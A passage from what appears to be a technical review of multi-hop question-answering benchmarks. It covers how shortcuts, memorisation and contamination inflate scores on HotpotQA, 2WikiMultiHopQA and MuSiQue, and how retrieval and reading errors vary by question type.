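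The last row is the most damaging for 2WikiMultiHopQA, because a model that isn't shown the question still scores 50.1. It also identifies the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0, probably because the gold paragraphs often refer to each other and the distractors don't. Matching distractors by type doesn't remove these links. Once the model has found a film and its director, it has only a few likely facts to choose from, and for many other questions the answer is yes or no.

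The difference between the human score and the disconnected score is 40 points on MuSiQue, compared with 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16 on HotpotQA. A system that scores 70 on MuSiQue has almost certainly done something that the shortcut models couldn't, whereas a score of 70 on HotpotQA is barely above what they reached.

But this doesn't mean that the models of 2022 relied on shortcuts any less when they answered MuSiQue questions. The model design used for the probe, when trained normally, scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. On each benchmark, it could reach about 80% of its normal score without joining facts, so both its normal score and its score without joining facts were lower on MuSiQue by about the same proportion.

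The objection about filtering also applies to MuSiQue, since the researchers used Longformer to select questions and then tested Longformer models on them. They checked whether an older type of neural network would do better, but it did much worse, at 13.6. When they removed the filters, the single-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. When they kept the filters but used an ordinary random split between training and test data, it rose to 85.1. That is close to the 86.7 that a single-hop model averaged on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from a small set of templates and relations. Much of what looks like single-paragraph reasoning may be familiarity with near-identical training questions.

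### Current models and missing evidence

Most of these findings concern models trained on the benchmark itself, which could therefore learn its quirks. Current language models usually answer without such training. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three of them: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

For each question, the models first got all of the evidence. The researchers then deleted one piece of gold evidence at a time and asked again. They call the main result the behavioral necessity rate: among questions that a model answered correctly at first, the average share of deletions after which it no longer did. If $H_i$ is the set of gold pieces for question $i$, $D_{ih}$ is 1 when the model is still right without piece $h$, and $I$ is the set of questions it first got right, then

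$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

As a control, they deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. They used 300 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 790 from MuSiQue. They also included 300 each from two collections with plausible false chains: FalseCoTQA (2025), here in its MuSiQue version, and Plausible Distractors (2024), which is based on HotpotQA. These are the averages for the three models, in percent:

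| Benchmark | BNR | Correct with all evidence | Correct with irrelevant text deleted | Correct with one gold piece deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, about five out of six correct answers stayed correct after a deletion. Guessing between two options can't explain a share this large. A model that failed every chain question after a deletion and guessed correctly on half of the comparisons would have a BNR of about 90% on HotpotQA and 77% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, given their usual mix of questions.

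The shortcuts from 2019 can't explain all of it either, because they only help a reader find the sentence with the answer. A HotpotQA question has two gold paragraphs. If deleting the supporting sentences from the paragraph with the answer always made the model fail, and deleting them from the other paragraph never did, the BNR on bridge questions would be 50%. The observed BNR was 16.6%, so models often gave the right answer even after the supporting sentences were deleted from the paragraph with the answer.

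They may have remembered it from training. They may also have found it elsewhere in the text, because the test on these two benchmarks deletes only the marked sentences and leaves the rest of the paragraph. On MuSiQue it deletes the whole paragraph, which could account for part of MuSiQue's higher rate. Tao and colleagues don't give separate results for bridge and comparison questions.

A low BNR has the same ambiguity as a high score on the 2020 probe. The instructions told models to give only an answer, so a model missing a piece of evidence was likely to guess. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures whether an answer survives the removal of evidence and can't show whether the model used that evidence when it was present.

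### Closing off the other routes

The more informative part of *REALHOP* is what happened when the researchers rebuilt the MuSiQue questions so that other routes would fail. In their illustration, a question asks which museum displays the manuscript by a man's son. They made three changes:

- They replaced the people and things in the question with invented ones, so that a model can't remember the answer. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and the museum becomes Harbor Museum.
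- They split some facts in two. One sentence lists the son's manuscript, *Winter Letters*, under entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the place where entry E7 is on display.
- They added complete competing chains. Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A reader who merely looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two, and has to check which author is the son.

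A competing chain leads to an answer, whereas an ordinary distractor may only resemble the question. It also copies more than the last step of the reasoning, which is all that Jiang and Bansal's fakes copy.

Across all 790 rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. About two-thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain. Two people checked a sample of 100 questions, with a third settling disagreements, and found errors in the evidence for only two of them.

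The researchers then added the changes in stages to 73 of the questions. "Strict" chains break the question's conditions only at the step they target, while "flexible" ones may also break them later:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
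| The same, plus flexible competing chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, plus strict competing chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, plus both kinds | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

With invented names and rewritten evidence, the BNR more than doubled, but accuracy hardly changed. The current models had often been able to answer without the evidence, but they used it when they needed it. Adding competing chains removed most of the remaining ways to answer without joining the evidence and lowered these models' scores by about 10 more points.

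The older models were much easier to mislead. GPT-4o fell from 71.2% to 16.4%, and DeepSeek R1 from 84.9% to 37.0%. Both had done fairly well on the original questions, so a respectable score there was weak evidence that a model could pick the right chain when several were available. For the current models, 82.8% on the hardest version is good evidence that they can usually combine two to four facts from supplied text. However, the invented facts appear in rather artificial sentences, and the researchers did not rebuild HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in this way.

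The closest evidence for HotpotQA comes from Plausible Distractors, whose questions include two paragraphs that form false chains. The three models answered 87.8% correctly, slightly more than on a separate sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions, so the false chains rarely led to wrong answers. Deleting one piece of gold evidence roughly halved their accuracy. The names are still real, so the models could have recalled some of the answers they still got right from memory. Accuracy was lower on FalseCoTQA, at 63.8% with all the evidence, compared with 87.4% on the ordinary MuSiQue sample. CRiT-QA (2026) also uses counterfactual chains, but Tao and colleagues did not include it in their audit.

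The amount of surrounding text also seems to matter. Tao and colleagues wrote 216 questions with competing chains and scattered the evidence through documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, while the other 14 models scored between 26% and 55%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 41.2%, compared with 83.5% on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions. The questions differ as well as the length, but two facts are clearly easy to join in the ten short paragraphs of HotpotQA's distractor setting.

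## Answering from memory

Current models kept answering correctly after Tao and colleagues deleted part of the evidence, possibly because the models had already learned the answers in training. This is likely for both benchmarks, since the development questions and answers have been public since 2018 for HotpotQA and 2020 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. HotpotQA's test answers are hidden, but that offers little protection because so much published work uses the development set. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* that test questions increasingly leak into training data as developers train models on text from the whole internet.

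A model can learn the facts needed to answer the questions without ever seeing the questions, because all the paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in training data. Removing every copy of the questions from that data would therefore not prevent a model from answering from memory.

Without documents, a model might therefore answer the Malfunkshun question in several ways. It may have memorised the question and its answer from HotpotQA's data file. It may know two separate facts, that Andrew Wood sang in Mother Love Bone and that he had earlier sung in Malfunkshun, and combine them. It may have read one sentence that already links the two bands, so it doesn't need to combine facts. Or it may name a Seattle band at random, which is rarely right here, though a random guess is right half the time on a question with two options.

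A closed-book score counts all of these equally. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI systems that search the web, warns that a correct closed-book answer doesn't prove memorisation, because a model with broad knowledge can answer questions it has never seen.

### Closed-book scores

Three papers from 2026 report closed-book results on these benchmarks. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, and Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, both used 1,000 questions per benchmark. Their pooled corpora have exactly the same numbers of passages, so the questions are almost certainly the same too. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, took the first 500 questions in each file, which is not a random sample. The scores are F1:

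| Model | Source | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Kim and colleagues | 39.7 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | Kim and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jenkins and colleagues | 53.2 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Ming and colleagues | 55.1 | 63.8 | 45.6 |

On all three benchmarks, GLM-5.1 without documents scored about three-quarters of the F1 it scored with five passages from a standard search. Newer models also tend to score higher without documents. On the same 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o-mini. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table, so they would probably score even higher.

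MuSiQue filtered out questions whose first step could be answered without a paragraph, but this only removed questions whose first step the models of the time could answer that way. GLM-5.1 now scores 45.6 from memory on the questions that passed the filter.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that HotpotQA is the least informative of the three benchmarks because it has many shortcuts and models have memorised its answers. As evidence, they contrast Gemini's closed-book score on HotpotQA with its much lower score on MuSiQue. But Gemini's closed-book exact match was about the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA (39.6) as on HotpotQA (39.5). MuSiQue also has longer chains and almost no questions that can be guessed, so Gemini's lower score there doesn't show that models have memorised less of it. In the paper's retrieval tests, HotpotQA was also the only one of the three benchmarks on which a rival system was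 more accurate than Jenkins and colleagues' own.

GLM-5.1 took 24.7 seconds per HotpotQA question without documents and 16.3 seconds with dense retrieval, a difference Ming and colleagues attribute to longer generation. This is slight evidence that the model was working through separate facts, since reproducing a stored answer shouldn't require a longer response. The model could also have been going back and forth between guesses.

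### Separating knowledge from chance

Guessing inflates closed-book scores on comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 23.1, about what random guessing on the two-option questions would earn.

For GLM-5.1, a rough correction is possible because Ming and colleagues give its closed-book F1 for each question type. The earlier formula for guessing on two-option questions also works in reverse. If the model scores $s$ and its guesses are right with probability $g$, the share of answers it knows is

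$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

The last column below gives the chance of recalling each fact that would produce this share, if the model recalls each one independently.

| Type | Facts needed | Closed-book F1 | Guessing floor | Estimated share known | Implied recall per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 81.5 | 50 | 63% | 79% |
| Bridge-comparison | 4 | 68.9 | 50 | 38% | 78% |
| Inference | 2 | 64.3 | about 0 | 64% | 80% |
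| Compositional | 2 | 52.3 | about 0 | 52% | 72% |

Bridge-comparison questions have the second-highest score but the lowest estimated share of known answers. If the 500 questions have the usual mix of types, lucky guesses account for about 11 of the 64 points GLM-5.1 scored overall, so most of its closed-book score reflects something it had learned.

The implied recall per fact is similar for all four types, which is the pattern a model would produce if it recalled single facts and combined them. If it had mostly memorised test items, it should know about as large a share of the bridge-comparison questions as of the other types. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample has only about 110 bridge-comparison questions, so the 38% could be off by 17 points in either direction.

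The calculation also counts informed guesses as knowledge. A model that can recall that one film is from the silent era and the other is recent can usually pick the director who was born first without recalling either birth date. The inference score is probably too high as well, because most of those questions are about families, and a wrong relative with the right surname earns partial F1 credit.

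### Changing the facts

Researchers can also make memory useless by changing the facts in the text. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to replace names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. In one rewritten passage, the coach of the Chinese national basketball team is a fictional person named Alice Brown. A language model then wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question about each passage, and people checked the questions.

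GPT-4 scored 82.3 F1 on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions but 62.8 on the two-hop questions about rewritten passages. Wu and colleagues see this gap as a sign that memory inflates scores on the older benchmarks. But the two sets contain different questions, and a difference in difficulty alone could explain much of the gap. Even with the original passages, GPT-4 scored only 67.4 on 300 2WikiMultiHopQA questions.

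A closer comparison uses another 300 passages, all taken from HotpotQA, at each stage of rewriting. The scores are again F1:

| Model | Original passages | Key terms replaced | Key terms replaced and text reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 60.2 |

Replacing the key terms lowered these scores by 6 to 9 points. Rewording then lowered them by another 3 to 7, even though the facts were already invented and memory could be of little help. The editing must therefore have made the questions harder or introduced errors, and this probably explains part of the first drop too. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the main set, and it flagged about 6% of the two-hop questions as having answers that didn't follow from the text. For these older models, memory probably added less than 9 points when the passage was provided.

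Models can still use other shortcuts when the facts are invented. GPT-4 got both steps and the final answer right on 36.3% of the two-hop questions. On another 8%, its final answer was right even though it got at least one step wrong.

### Two worlds with the same structure

*CofCA*'s main weakness is that its real and invented questions don't match. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) solved this by building two versions of the same small encyclopedia from Wikidata. Both versions have 6,290 documents, with the same sentences and links, but one uses real names and the other uses invented ones. The renaming is consistent. Because Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

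The 1,200 questions also come in pairs. One real-world question asks who Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the renamed world, the actor is Derek Veylan, his birthplace is Metronis and the answer is Altheon Metronis. Both versions need the same reasoning, so the difference in F1 between them measures how much knowledge of the real world helps.

Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different kinds of help:

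- **Closed-book:** the models scored about 20 on the real questions and almost 0 on the renamed ones.
- **One search before answering:** scores rose in both worlds, but the gap widened, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini.
- **Searching and reasoning in turns:** the gap was 5.2 points smaller than in the closed-book test for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points smaller for Gemini.
- **Ten supplied documents, including all the gold ones:** the models did as well in the renamed world as in the real one, or better.

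Contamination can hardly explain the closed-book score of 20, because the researchers had newly generated the questions and the models were unlikely to have memorised them as test items. Knowledge of the real world was enough to answer some of them, and the same must be true of many HotpotQA questions.

The test with ten documents closely resembles HotpotQA's distractor setting, and its result suggests that memory adds little to a capable model's score when the model has all the evidence. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names can even lower the score, because what a model remembers may interfere with what it reads. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found that invented names and rewritten evidence lowered the accuracy of current models on MuSiQue questions by only 2 points.

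Memory matters more when the system has to search. The search tool found less of the evidence in the renamed world, which Gu and colleagues identify as a main cause of the remaining gap. The tool used GPT-5-mini to index the documents, and that model's familiarity with real names may have helped there too. Scores in the pooled-corpus and full-wiki settings may therefore depend more on memory than scores in the distractor setting, even for systems that read every document they retrieve.

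### Using recent facts

Questions about recent events also make it harder for a model to answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on little-known facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model tested scored below 2% without search. On BrowseComp, an older benchmark of hard web-search questions, one model answered 44.5% of the questions without search when given four attempts at each.

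*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four-option questions about events of 2024. The models were trained before that year. They scored between 28% and 33% without documents, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and between 65% and 75% with retrieval. A model trained in 2026 has probably read about many of those events, so it may be able to answer some of the questions from memory.

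### Subtracting the closed-book score

An easier approach is to keep the old questions and subtract the model's score without documents from its score with them. GLM-5.1 with dense retrieval scores 76 F1 on HotpotQA and 82 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the subtraction leaves 21 and 18 points.

Subtracting the closed-book score assumes that a model still gives its remembered answers once it has documents, which isn't always true. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemini 3 Flash had an exact match of 39.6 closed-book and 36.1 after a single search, so this method gives retrieval a contribution of −3.5 points. *LiveBrowseComp* found a larger effect when it removed all the useful documents from a search tool but left the misleading ones. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions with no tool and 6.2% with the altered tool.

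Subtracting closed-book results can also miss part of what memory contributes. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5, when writing search queries for MuSiQue questions, often filled in bridge entities that no document had supplied. A model that remembers the bridge entity but not the final fact fails the closed-book test, yet it has only one hop left to search for. For this reason, Kim and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini in their main experiments. They also tried requiring a supporting document for every answer on 634 MuSiQue questions, and exact match went from 47.5 to 47.6. The small change is reassuring, but a model can find a document to support an answer it already remembered.

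Jenkins and colleagues weight each question instead of subtracting. They ask the model the question ten times without documents and compute

$$w = -\log_2 r$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that were right. If all ten attempts are right, a correct answer by the full system counts for nothing. If five are right it counts for 1, and if only one is right it counts for about 3.3. Repeated attempts also deal better with luck. A single closed-book attempt would remove about half of the two-option questions on which the model was merely guessing, whereas here such a question usually gets a weight near 1.

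The paper uses these weights to calculate the number of tokens used per weighted correct answer. Its totals imply that the average correct answer from the paper's own system, using Gemini, had a weight of 1.4 on HotpotQA, 1.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.5 on MuSiQue. Correct answers on the first two benchmarks were therefore much more often ones that Gemini could have given without documents. Even with the weights, the system trails its rival on HotpotQA. The rival leads by 16% in weighted correct answers, compared with 7% in ordinary exact match, so its lead can't have come from questions that Gemini could already answer without documents.

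### When recall is also reasoning

A correct closed-book answer can still involve multi-hop reasoning. To work out from memory whether the director of *La La Land* was born before the director of *Tenet*, a model has to recall both directors and their birth dates, then compare the dates, combining the same facts as a reader would.

Whether an answer from memory should count depends on the purpose of the test. Yang and colleagues designed HotpotQA to test whether systems could find and read evidence, and for that purpose a remembered answer is contamination. If the aim is to learn whether a model can combine facts at all, a remembered answer is relevant evidence. But the score then also depends on how much the model knows, so it can rise with no improvement in reasoning.

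A few tests would help to separate these abilities:

- **Ask for each fact separately, without documents.** A model that answers the full question but doesn't know who directed *Tenet* has not combined the facts. It has guessed or has memorised the answer.
- **Write new questions from the same facts.** The *Tenet* question could pair the film with a different one, or ask whose director was born last. A model that had memorised the published item would do much worse on these.
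- **Change a fact in the supplied paragraph.** If the paragraph gives Nolan's year of birth as 1990, a model that relies on the text will answer *La La Land*, and one that relies on memory will answer *Tenet*.

Even if a model passes the first two tests, its training data may have included a sentence that already combined the facts, such as one listing several directors by age. To rule that out for real people and films, researchers would have to search all of that data, which most developers don't publish.

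## Which question types are hard, and for which systems

Comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA were much harder than chain questions for the baseline system when the dataset came out in 2020, but they are the easiest type for GLM-5.1, a recent language model that Ming and colleagues tested in 2026. The table below gives F1 by question type for GLM-5.1 and for the baseline in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*.

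| Type | 2020 baseline, ten supplied paragraphs | GLM-5.1, five retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 62.6 | 80.4 |
| Compositional | 59.9 | 67.7 |
| Comparison | 27.9 | 98.1 |
| Bridge-comparison | 20.5 | 92.4 |

The new order holds across several retrieval systems. Ming and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 with seven, and with each one it scored highest on comparison questions and lowest on either compositional or inference questions.

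The two columns come from different tests. The baseline got all the gold paragraphs, mixed with distractors, while GLM-5.1 got only the five passages that dense retrieval picked from a pool of 3,440. Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. GLM-5.1 could therefore fail a question because retrieval missed a gold paragraph, which couldn't happen to the baseline. This disadvantage makes its 70-point lead on comparisons more impressive, and it may be why its lead on compositional questions is only 8 points.

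### Comparing two values

The 2020 baseline extended HotpotQA's 2018 model, which first classifies the answer as "yes", "no" or a piece of text. If it is a piece of text, the model copies the most probable one from the paragraphs. This suits chain questions, because the answer is often next to words that match the question, such as "born in". But the model has no separate step for comparing two dates, so to answer "Who was born first?", it has to learn from examples which name to copy.

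The baseline identified the supporting sentences of bridge-comparison questions well (89.2 F1) but rarely gave the right answer, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle. Filtering the test questions with a single-hop model probably also lowered the baseline's comparison scores.

HotpotQA's 2018 results show a milder version of the same weakness. In the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues' model scored 59.1 F1 on bridge questions and 55.1 on comparison questions. Guessing between two options would score not much below 55, so the 4-point gap understates how much worse the model was at comparisons. They thought comparison questions might need a better neural architecture.

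Current language models can write down two dates and then say which is earlier. Most of the remaining difficulty for them is finding the two facts, and the question names both entities to look up.

### Finding the second paragraph

When Yang and colleagues moved their model from the distractor setting to the full-wiki setting, its F1 on bridge questions fell from 59.1 to 30.4. On comparison questions, which usually name both entities, F1 fell only from 55.1 to 50.7.

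The score on comparison questions could not have fallen much, though, because guessing alone would score about 50. Measuring the search separately from the answers is a better test.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, did this by scoring each question's supplied paragraphs for similarity to the question, using embeddings. The measure was AUC, short for "area under the curve". If $g$ is a randomly chosen gold paragraph, $d$ a randomly chosen distractor and $s$ the similarity score, then, ignoring ties,

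$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(g) > s(d)\big)$$

An AUC of 1 means that every gold paragraph scores above every distractor, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. Kumar calculated it separately for gold paragraphs that contain the answer and for those that don't:

| Question type | Gold paragraph without the answer | Gold paragraph with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA bridge | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| HotpotQA comparison | 0.969 | 0.972 |
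| 2WikiMultiHopQA compositional | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA inference | 0.972 | 0.683 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA comparison | 0.976 | 0.974 |

For comparisons, both paragraphs are easy to find. For chains, the paragraph with the answer is much harder to find than the other one. For example, the question about the actress who played Corliss Archer contains the film title *Kiss and Tell* but not the name Shirley Temple. An AUC of 0.796 means that about one in five distractors looks more like the question than the answer paragraph does, which is between one and two distractors out of eight. For compositional questions, it is more than two.

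The answer paragraph is easier to find in HotpotQA than in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was built with checks that keep the starting entity's name out of that paragraph. It is also easier to find because some of HotpotQA's bridge questions are intersection questions, which describe the answer directly.

Kumar repeated the test on 200 HotpotQA questions with three embedding models. All three found the paragraph that lacks the answer more easily than the one that contains it, by 0.107 to 0.150, so the cause is probably the wording of the questions rather than a defect in one model.

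Some systems make this problem worse by checking each retrieved paragraph separately and discarding any that doesn't seem to support an answer. A paragraph about Shirley Temple's career doesn't say who played Corliss Archer, so a filter that tests it against the whole question may reject it. Kumar tested such a filter with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Filtering lowered exact match by 13.4 points on HotpotQA and 6.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with giving the model all five retrieved paragraphs. Fewer than half of the gold paragraphs reached the model.

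The filter works better when it tests a paragraph against the right sub-question, such as which government position Shirley Temple held. Kumar measured this on MuSiQue, which supplies the sub-questions. With these sub-questions, the AUC for finding the paragraph needed at a later step rose from 0.546 to 0.840, but it reached only 0.637 when a language model wrote the sub-question after seeing the top retrieved paragraph.

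### What better search improves

If chains are hard because of the missing name, better search should raise scores on chains much more than on comparisons. Two experiments can be used to check this.

In *IndexRAG*, Bao and Shi (2026) had a language model find entities that appear in several documents and write extra sentences to link them before any questions arrived. For a question about where the director of the film *Aylwin* was born, ordinary retrieval returned the film's paragraph but not the one about its director, Henry Edwards, and GPT-4o-mini answered "Henry Edwards". With the extra sentences in the index, the search also returned his birthplace, and the model correctly answered Weston-super-Mare.

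Ming and colleagues instead changed how the model searches. Their system, LLM-Wiki, rewrites the documents as linked pages and lets GLM-5.1 search, read and follow links before it answers. To find when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died, the model opens John's page, follows a link to his father, Ernest I, and reads the date there.

| Type | Gain from extra linking sentences, GPT-4o-mini (EM) | Gain from LLM-Wiki over dense retrieval, GLM-5.1 (F1) |
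|---|---|---|
| Compositional | +5.7 | +15.6 |
| Inference | +3.7 | +10.5 |
| Comparison | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Bridge-comparison | +0.2 | +5.9 |

Both systems improved results most on chain questions, as expected, though GLM-5.1 had almost no room to improve on comparison questions. Besides changing the search, LLM-Wiki has the model read rewritten pages and lets it take many more steps, which may explain some of its 15.6-point gain on compositional questions.

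Only one of the two methods improved results on bridge-comparison questions. Bao and Shi suggest that their linking sentences usually cover just one of the two chains in such a question. A model that follows links can complete both chains.

GLM-5.1 scored 92.4 on bridge-comparisons with dense retrieval, which is surprisingly high because two of the four gold paragraphs are about people the question doesn't name, and the model received only five passages. When asked whether *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go* has the older director, for example, it received the pages for both films and three irrelevant passages, and chose the wrong film. The model must often have answered bridge-comparisons correctly without all four paragraphs, by guessing or from memory, since it scored 68.9 on this type with no documents.

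Compositional questions were still the lowest-scoring type with LLM-Wiki, at 83.3. Errors in the benchmark may account for part of the shortfall. A slightly wrong birth date in Wikidata will rarely change which of two people was born first, but a system that answers a question about that date correctly will lose credit.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

Finding every paragraph doesn't guarantee a right answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG*, describe LogicRAG, a system that splits a question into sub-questions, works out which depend on others and searches for them in that order. Using GPT-4o-mini, it had these accuracies:

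| Benchmark | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Comparison | 83% |
| HotpotQA | Bridge | 58% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Comparison | 89% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bridge-comparison | 67% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Compositional | 50% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Inference | 39% |

A system designed to follow chains still failed half of the compositional questions. These figures don't show whether it did not find the paragraphs or misread them.

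Inference questions were harder than compositional ones for LogicRAG but easier for GLM-5.1. The choice of metric could explain some of this difference, because F1 gives partial credit for naming the wrong member of the right family. The 2020 baseline scored 2.7 points higher on inference questions than on compositional ones by F1, but 9.3 points lower by exact match.

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) reports whether its system collected all the evidence for each question. GPT-4o chose evidence from the paragraphs supplied with the question, then answered using only that evidence. On HotpotQA, bridge questions made up 90.4% of the cases with missing evidence and 83.8% of the wrong answers.

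Those large shares partly reflect the makeup of HotpotQA's development set, where about 80% of questions are bridge questions. If the sample had the same mix, a bridge question was about 2.4 times as likely as a comparison question to have missing evidence, but only 1.3 times as likely to get a wrong answer.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 62.7% of the wrong answers were to compositional questions, 21.0% to inference questions, 11.3% to bridge-comparison questions and 5.1% to comparison questions. Comparison questions make up about 30% of the dataset, so their small share of the errors is not explained by rarity.

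Nahid and Rafiei report GPT-4o's failures with complete evidence in two different ways. In the text, they write that GPT-4o had complete evidence for about 37% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and 33% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a table, they present almost the same numbers as the share of questions with complete evidence that GPT-4o got wrong.

The table also gives the error rate when evidence was missing, so it is possible to work out what its version implies. Let $a$ be the error rate with complete evidence, $b$ the error rate with incomplete evidence and $e$ the overall error rate. The share of questions with complete evidence, $x$, must satisfy

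$$ax + b(1-x) = e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{b-e}{b-a}$$

and the share of wrong answers that came with complete evidence is $ax/e$. For HotpotQA, $a$ is 0.371, $b$ is 0.574 and $e$ is 0.458, taking $e$ from the exact-match score. The result is 46%. For 2WikiMultiHopQA it is 36%. On either account, between a third and a half of the wrong answers came after the system had found everything it needed.

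Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, report much higher shares. They used a search system called KET-RAG, which gives the model about 10,000 tokens of text and extracted facts per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answer was somewhere in that text in 84% of the errors on HotpotQA and 80% of those on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For Llama 3.3 70B with a more structured prompt, the shares were 74% and 69%.

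These shares are higher partly because the test is looser. A search passes if the answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, and the answer to a comparison is often a name already in the question. The retrieved text can contain the film title *Monster A Go-Go*, for example, without giving either director's birth date. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the search passed this test for 81.0% of questions, but only 69.4% when Zarrinkia and colleagues also required the text to contain the entities that link the question to the answer. On HotpotQA, the added requirement lowered the figure only slightly, from 90.8% to 88.2%.

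The structured prompt gives clearer evidence of reading failures because it leaves the search unchanged. With this prompt, the model writes the question as a database query and then fills in the unknowns one at a time from the text. This raised accuracy on bridge-comparison questions by 18.2 points for the 8B model and 28.1 for the 70B model, so the models had been failing many questions that they could answer from the same text. The smallest gain, 3.7 points, was on inference questions, which still require the model to know, for example, that a grandchild is a child's child.

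Reading comprehension limits some models more than others. Kumar gave three small Qwen models only the gold paragraphs. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an exact match of 10.8 on HotpotQA, so better search could not have helped it much. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 55.0. Nahid and Rafiei gave GPT-4o only the gold sentences, and it reached 64.8. Its F1 was 77.8, so some of its remaining errors are probably differences in wording.

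Better reader models gain more from better search. The smallest Qwen model did no better with the gold paragraphs than with the output of the best search method, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.6 points higher on HotpotQA with the gold paragraphs.

Among large models, the effect of changing the reader varies by benchmark. When Ming and colleagues replaced GLM-5.1 with GPT-4o and kept the same dense retrieval, F1 fell from 76.4 to 74.1 on HotpotQA and from 81.5 to 63.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They don't report GPT-4o's scores by question type, so it is unclear which types account for the larger drop.

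### How the mix of types changes the overall score

An overall score depends on the mix of question types, which differs between the two benchmarks. If $w_t$ is the share of questions of type $t$ and $F_t$ is the system's score on that type, the overall score is

$$F = \sum_t w_t F_t$$

The calculation below shows how much the difference in question mix affects GLM-5.1's overall score with dense retrieval. It weights the model's 2WikiMultiHopQA score for each question type first by that dataset's mix and then by HotpotQA's, which is about 80% bridge and 20% comparison. It uses the compositional score as an estimate of the score on HotpotQA's bridge questions.

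| Type | F1 | Share in 2WikiMultiHopQA | Points | Share in HotpotQA | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, or bridge | 67.7 | 45.2% | 30.6 | 80% | 54.2 |
| Comparison | 98.1 | 30.1% | 29.5 | 20% | 19.6 |
| Bridge-comparison | 92.4 | 20.9% | 19.3 | none | 0 |
| Inference | 80.4 | 3.9% | 3.1 | none | 0 |
| Overall | | | 82.5 | | 73.8 |

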